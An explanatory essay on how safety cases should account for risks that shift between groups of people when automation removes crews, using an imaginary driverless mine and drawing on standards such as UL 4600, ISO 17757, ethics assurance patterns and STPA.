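The mine is a closer case because each driver gains only about three times as much safety as each maintenance worker loses. A driver's yearly risk falls by 1 in 10,000, while a maintenance worker's rises by about 1 in 33,000. A maintenance worker could fairly ask the mine to spend some of its savings on making the trucks safer to approach before it calls the change a success.

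## How should a safety case account for risks that move?

A maintenance worker can make that request only if somebody has written down that the change makes maintenance more dangerous. The safety case is the natural place to record this. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and spread to offshore oil after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. A safety case that covers only an oil platform includes most of the people the platform can kill while a crew works there, but it may include nobody once automation has removed the crew.

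To record a risk that has moved, a safety case has to list risks separately for each group of people, compare them with a baseline, and track them beyond the operator's site and staff. Current guidance only partly covers these three requirements.

### What current guidance requires

UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles, requires a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it as a standard that sets objectives without prescribing how to show that a system meets them. The standard has chapters on people around the vehicle and on maintenance, so a case that follows it should cover pedestrians and mechanics. It also requires companies to track safety indicators on the road, which could reveal harm outside their control if they choose indicators for it. But it sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't require a comparison with human drivers.

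ISO 17757 covers the safety of autonomous mining machines and their supporting systems. Its drafters met their counterparts on the Western Australian mining code in 2014 to keep the two documents consistent. A mine that meets the standard still has to work out which of its workers are worse off than before automation.

That code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), comes closer to requiring a baseline. It warns that autonomous technology will change a mine's established safety systems, and recommends identifying those changes and their risks. Its three main questions for risk management concern possible incidents, their consequences and the available controls, but not who is exposed. It also excludes remote operations centres, so a mine could follow it closely and never consider its controllers' health. (The general duty of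 care in mining law still applies to them.)

The University of York's method is more detailed. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, take engineers through eight stages, from defining where a system will operate to verifying that it is safe there. They acknowledge that autonomous operation introduces new risks, which have to be weighed against its safety benefits, but they leave that tradeoff to other guidance and start from someone else's definition of "sufficiently safe". Their method also covers only one system at a time and only the work done before it enters service, so a company needs another method for a cooperating fleet and for risks that appear in use.

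Bloomfield and colleagues wrote safety case templates for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, covering safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learning sensor and later changes to the system. The templates are organised by the parts of the system, so the company has to add the groups of people at risk itself. But they include a useful concept called a defeater, which is a reason to think that a claim is false or poorly supported. For example, a reviewer might write "nobody has counted the tyre fitters" beside a claim about total risk, and the company would then have to answer it.

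### An ethics argument built around people

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) organises the argument around the people affected. It uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. The paper illustrates the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service, but the pattern also works for the imaginary mine.

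The analyst starts by listing who benefits. For each group, the list gives the kind of benefit, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. Then comes a list of who bears risk, with the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard. Whatever risk remains after the safeguards goes into a residual risk matrix. A third matrix records limits on people's autonomy, such as whether they consented and whether they can stop the machine. For the mine, the three matrices might be combined like this:

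| Group | Benefit | Residual risk | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former truck drivers | No more crashes or sore backs | Some lose their jobs | Had no say in the change |
| Other pit workers | None | 1 in 21,000 chance of death a year | Have to follow the trucks on a screen |
| Maintenance and recovery crews | None | 1 in 14,000 chance of death a year | Cannot lock a truck still themselves |
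| Controllers | Indoor work | Headaches, poor sleep | Cannot take breaks when they need them |
| Mine owner | Cheaper haulage | Financial loss after an accident | None |

The justice argument uses all three matrices and starts by ruling out certain combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must be compensated. Porter and colleagues assume that a company that can't remove such a combination should not deploy the system. This mine fails at the first step because two groups bear a risk and gain nothing. The company could pay them a share of the savings, but a lock that keeps a truck still while someone is on it would be better.

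Next, the analyst checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. In the robotaxi example, poorer residents might have to travel further for affordable transport. Finally, specialists and the affected groups go through the matrices together. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part because powerful parties could otherwise dominate.

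The pattern covers some people whom a safety engineer would probably leave out, such as taxi drivers who lose their jobs. But the residual risk matrix shows only the risk after the change. A reader would see that the maintenance crews' risk is 1 in 14,000 but not that it used to be 1 in 25,000, so the mine should add the "before" column from its risk table. Porter and colleagues admit that they have not yet defined how to measure many of the entries, including psychological harm.

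### Where AI safety cases draw the boundary

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, connect this kind of ethical argument to the engineering. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated one links the social, ethical and technical parts so that people can trace each claim and hold someone accountable for it. A grounded one follows established safety practice, such as paying attention to context and putting the most effort into the largest risks. They intend the approach for both narrow systems and general-purpose models.

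This boundary is wide enough to include people affected by the removal of staff, because the argument covers whether risk is distributed fairly. But an argument about a whole system might still describe only the new system. For example, it could include everyone near a driverless truck but omit the accidents that drivers used to prevent.

Safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models usually have a much narrower boundary. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), described 16 arguments that developers could use, none of which got full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems. They were concerned with catastrophe, which they defined as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". If a general-purpose model replaced the night staff at an ambulance dispatch centre and its mistakes caused five extra deaths a year, a case with that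 threshold would not cover those deaths.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this approach. They question whether a fault should count as a hazard only when it could cause enough damage, and ask who would decide. They also object that many of these cases rely on tests of a finished model, whereas aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, partly through testing. However, their worked example keeps catastrophe as its top-level concern, and its two hazards are deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Their changes improve the process but still leave out the people who depended on the dispatchers.

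AI developers could include risks that move in a comparative argument, one of the types of safety case argument that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies. A developer could use it to compare the model with the dispatchers it replaces.

### "Nobody is aboard, so nobody can be hurt"

This is probably the most tempting argument for an uncrewed operation, and it has a missing step. Bloomfield and colleagues use "side claims" to justify the step from evidence to conclusion. Written out in full, the argument is:

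- **Evidence:** nobody is aboard.
- **Side claim:** only people aboard can be hurt.
- **Conclusion:** nobody can be hurt.

The water-cart driver's injuries show that the side claim is false. A drone can also fall on a house, and an uncrewed ship can hit a fishing boat.

The evidence isn't always true either. In the 2019 near miss, two workers had to board stopped trucks. A machine that normally runs empty may have people on it when something goes wrong, which is when it is most dangerous.

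People can be harmed even when nobody is near the machines. Thieme and colleagues point out that a crash between two empty vehicles could block an evacuation or the way to a hospital. In September 2022, a robotaxi stopped on tram tracks in San Francisco and held up a tram with 140 passengers for seven minutes, though nobody was hurt.

The argument does support the narrower conclusion that the former crew can no longer die at work in that vehicle, but this conclusion fills only one row of the risk table.

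### A full argument, claim by claim

A complete argument for the driverless mine would need at least eight claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The baseline is fair. | The mine's realistic alternatives, including crewed trucks with collision avoidance, and records that define incidents the same way for each |
| The list covers every exposed group. | A record of everyone who comes near the trucks, including contractors and recovery crews, checked by workers and an outside reviewer |
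| Each safeguard the drivers provided has a replacement, or its loss is in the count. | Observation of drivers at work, near-miss reports and tests of each replacement |
| The mine has analysed shared causes of failure. | A list of shared software, maps and networks, an estimate of the beta factor, and outage drills |
| No group's risk exceeds its limit. | The yearly risk to the most exposed person in each group, set against the regulator's ceiling |
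| Total risk falls, even allowing for uncertainty. | Before-and-after estimates with ranges and break-even values |
| The mine has justified each remaining increase to the people who bear it. | Records of consultation, and of what the mine changed or paid as a result |
| Monitoring can reverse the decision. | Trigger values agreed in advance, and the staff and equipment to go back |

Thieme and colleagues note that human performance is hard to define as a baseline, because drivers differ by age, experience and country. One United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping instead provides a model of a competent and careful driver. This is a harder standard to meet than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired. A mine can observe its own drivers, so it needs a model less.

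An analyst could identify the safeguards that would be lost with the drivers by riding with several of them and writing down everything they do that protects someone else. A traction sensor and a controller who lowers the speed limit might replace a driver who slows down in the rain, and a temperature sensor might replace one who smells hot brakes. Nothing replaces a driver who stops to help at a crash, so the analyst has to estimate that loss or list it as unknown. The mine should test each replacement in the conditions in which people would need it, because a temperature sensor that reports over the wireless network, for example, is no use when the network is down.

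The imaginary mine's reduction in total risk depends mostly on its estimate of the risk to other pit workers, and disappears if the true risk is about 1.8 times that estimate. The mine can therefore claim a reduction only on the condition that the true risk is lower than that, and it has to give evidence that the condition holds.

Feakins and colleagues explain that in ordinary safety practice, a duty holder or "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk. At a mine this is a manager, who may never go near a stalled truck. The maintenance crews should see the risk estimate for their own work and be able to challenge it before the manager signs off.

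**Reversal.** Suppose the crewed mine had 20 near misses a year between trucks and other pit workers, an average of five a quarter. The mine agrees to suspend driverless haulage after any quarter with 11 or more. If the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of a suspension within a year is about 5%. If the rate has doubled, the chance is 88%. These figures assume that near misses are independent and that the mine records them the same way as before. The rule works only if the mine can return to crewed trucks. If it has dismissed its drivers and bought trucks without cabs, its only option is to stop hauling.

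### Finding transfers that failure analysis misses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommended for driverless mines, looks for accidents in which the parts work but the control of the whole system fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Here the loss is a worker's death, and the hazard is a truck that moves while someone is boarding it.
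2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with an arrow for each command and for each piece of information that comes back.
3. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. Find out why that could happen, and write a requirement that prevents it.

There are four ways for a command to be unsafe. The table applies them to the command to hold a truck still.

| Problem with the command | Example |
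|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A mechanic climbs up to a truck that is only waiting for an obstruction to clear |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The truck stops across the only road out of the pit during an emergency |
| It comes too early or too late | The truck stops after the mechanic has stepped onto the ladder |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold ends while two operators are still boarding |

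In the last example, the 2019 near miss, switching off other vehicles released the trucks. The resulting requirement is a lock that only the person boarding can release.

To find risks that move, the analyst can draw the control diagram twice, once with the driver and once without. In the second diagram, the driver's arrows have to connect to another person or system. For example, news of a wet road may now come from a water-cart driver's radio call, so the truck's safety depends on that call. New arrows show new work, such as boarding a stalled truck. For each new arrow, the analyst should identify the group of people affected and give them a row in the risk table.

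Hawkins and colleagues have a related technique for the machine's own decisions. The analyst compares the real situation with the machine's internal model of it, then goes through each action the machine could take. In their example of an office robot, an object in its path leads to a collision if the robot hasn't detected it and carries on. If the robot has detected the object and stops, it may obstruct the corridor. For a mine truck, the important case is one in which a person is on the ladder, but the truck registers the way as clear and drives off.

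STPA gives no probabilities, so it can identify the rows of a risk table but can't supply the numbers. It can also miss people who neither give nor receive commands. A resident under a drone's flight path, for example, won't appear in the control diagram, so the analyst should list each group's deaths as a separate loss.

### Where should the list stop?

One objection is that the list of affected people never ends. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* says that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, and calls only for sufficient confidence in it. Porter and colleagues ask how far the list should extend, since an autonomous system also affects the people who mine its minerals, those who label its training images, and future generations. They warn that a narrow scope makes the work manageable but can become "wilful myopia".

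A cut-off rule helps decide which items to leave out. The mine expects to prevent 0.011 deaths a year, so it could drop any item that couldn't plausibly exceed 1% of that, or 0.00011 deaths a year. However, 50 such items could together cancel half the gain, so the mine should also limit the total it drops, perhaps to a tenth of the gain. The rule also needs a test based on individual risk, because a small total can fall on one person. If a single technician who calibrates the sensors bore the whole 0.00011, that technician's yearly risk would be about 1 in 9,000, higher than that of any group in the table.

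Groups can also be too broad. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, where a single "people" category would hide important differences between adults and children. But they add that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. A sensible rule is to split a group only if its members face different hazards or need different safeguards.

A cut-off rule still requires a rough upper limit for each item. When nobody has one, as with rescues by passing cargo ships, the item should stay on the list as unknown, because dropping it would treat it as zero.

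### Risks that another organisation controls

A company may need help from others to assess risks it doesn't control. A robotaxi company knows where its cars stopped and for how long, and the ambulance service can estimate how many patients would die if ambulances arrived ten minutes late.

The Western Australian code already calls for a system's builders to tell the mine what they know about residual risk. This could extend to outsiders. A drone company could give its crash rate to the city it flies over, and a shipowner could tell salvors how to board an uncrewed ship and which valves they can work by hand.

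The weakness of shared responsibility is that each organisation can complete its own part while nobody adds the parts up, so a regulator or another named body has to be responsible for the total. Companies may also refuse to share what they know, as Waymo did when San Francisco asked how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. A regulator could make sharing this information a condition of approval, but that works only for companies that need its approval.

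### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection is that a larger safety case takes time, and people may die in the old operation while analysts finish it. How much this matters depends on how many deaths automation would prevent. A three-month study at the mine would delay a saving of 0.011 deaths a year, adding about 0.003 expected deaths. Suppose there is a 25% chance that driverless trucks would instead cause 0.011 extra deaths a year for 20 years, and that the study would reveal this. The study would then prevent 0.055 expected deaths, about 20 times as many as the delay would add.

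For shipping, the objection is much stronger. If crewless cargo ships were ready to replace the whole world fleet and would save 121 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 30 more seafarers died. Regulators could still be right to wait, but they should count those deaths when deciding.

More paperwork doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for frontier AI, partly for their effect on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case collects evidence throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but companies may not follow it. Paying an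 outside reviewer to look for defeaters would probably help more than making the safety case longer.

Staged approval can reduce the delay. The mine could start with 10 driverless trucks in a separate part of the pit, which would take a quarter of the drivers out of danger while the analysis continued. It would add trucks only if near misses stayed below the trigger and maintenance crews could board stalled trucks safely.

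However, a separate area has little ordinary traffic, so the trial would show little about the danger to water-cart drivers. A later stage that mixes crewed and driverless trucks could be more dangerous than using only one kind. A trial of ten trucks is also unlikely to reveal a rare fault in their shared software. And if the mine sells its old trucks after the first stage, the regulator will find it hard to refuse the second. Approval for the first stage should therefore require the mine to keep enough crewed trucks and qualified drivers to return to crewed operation.
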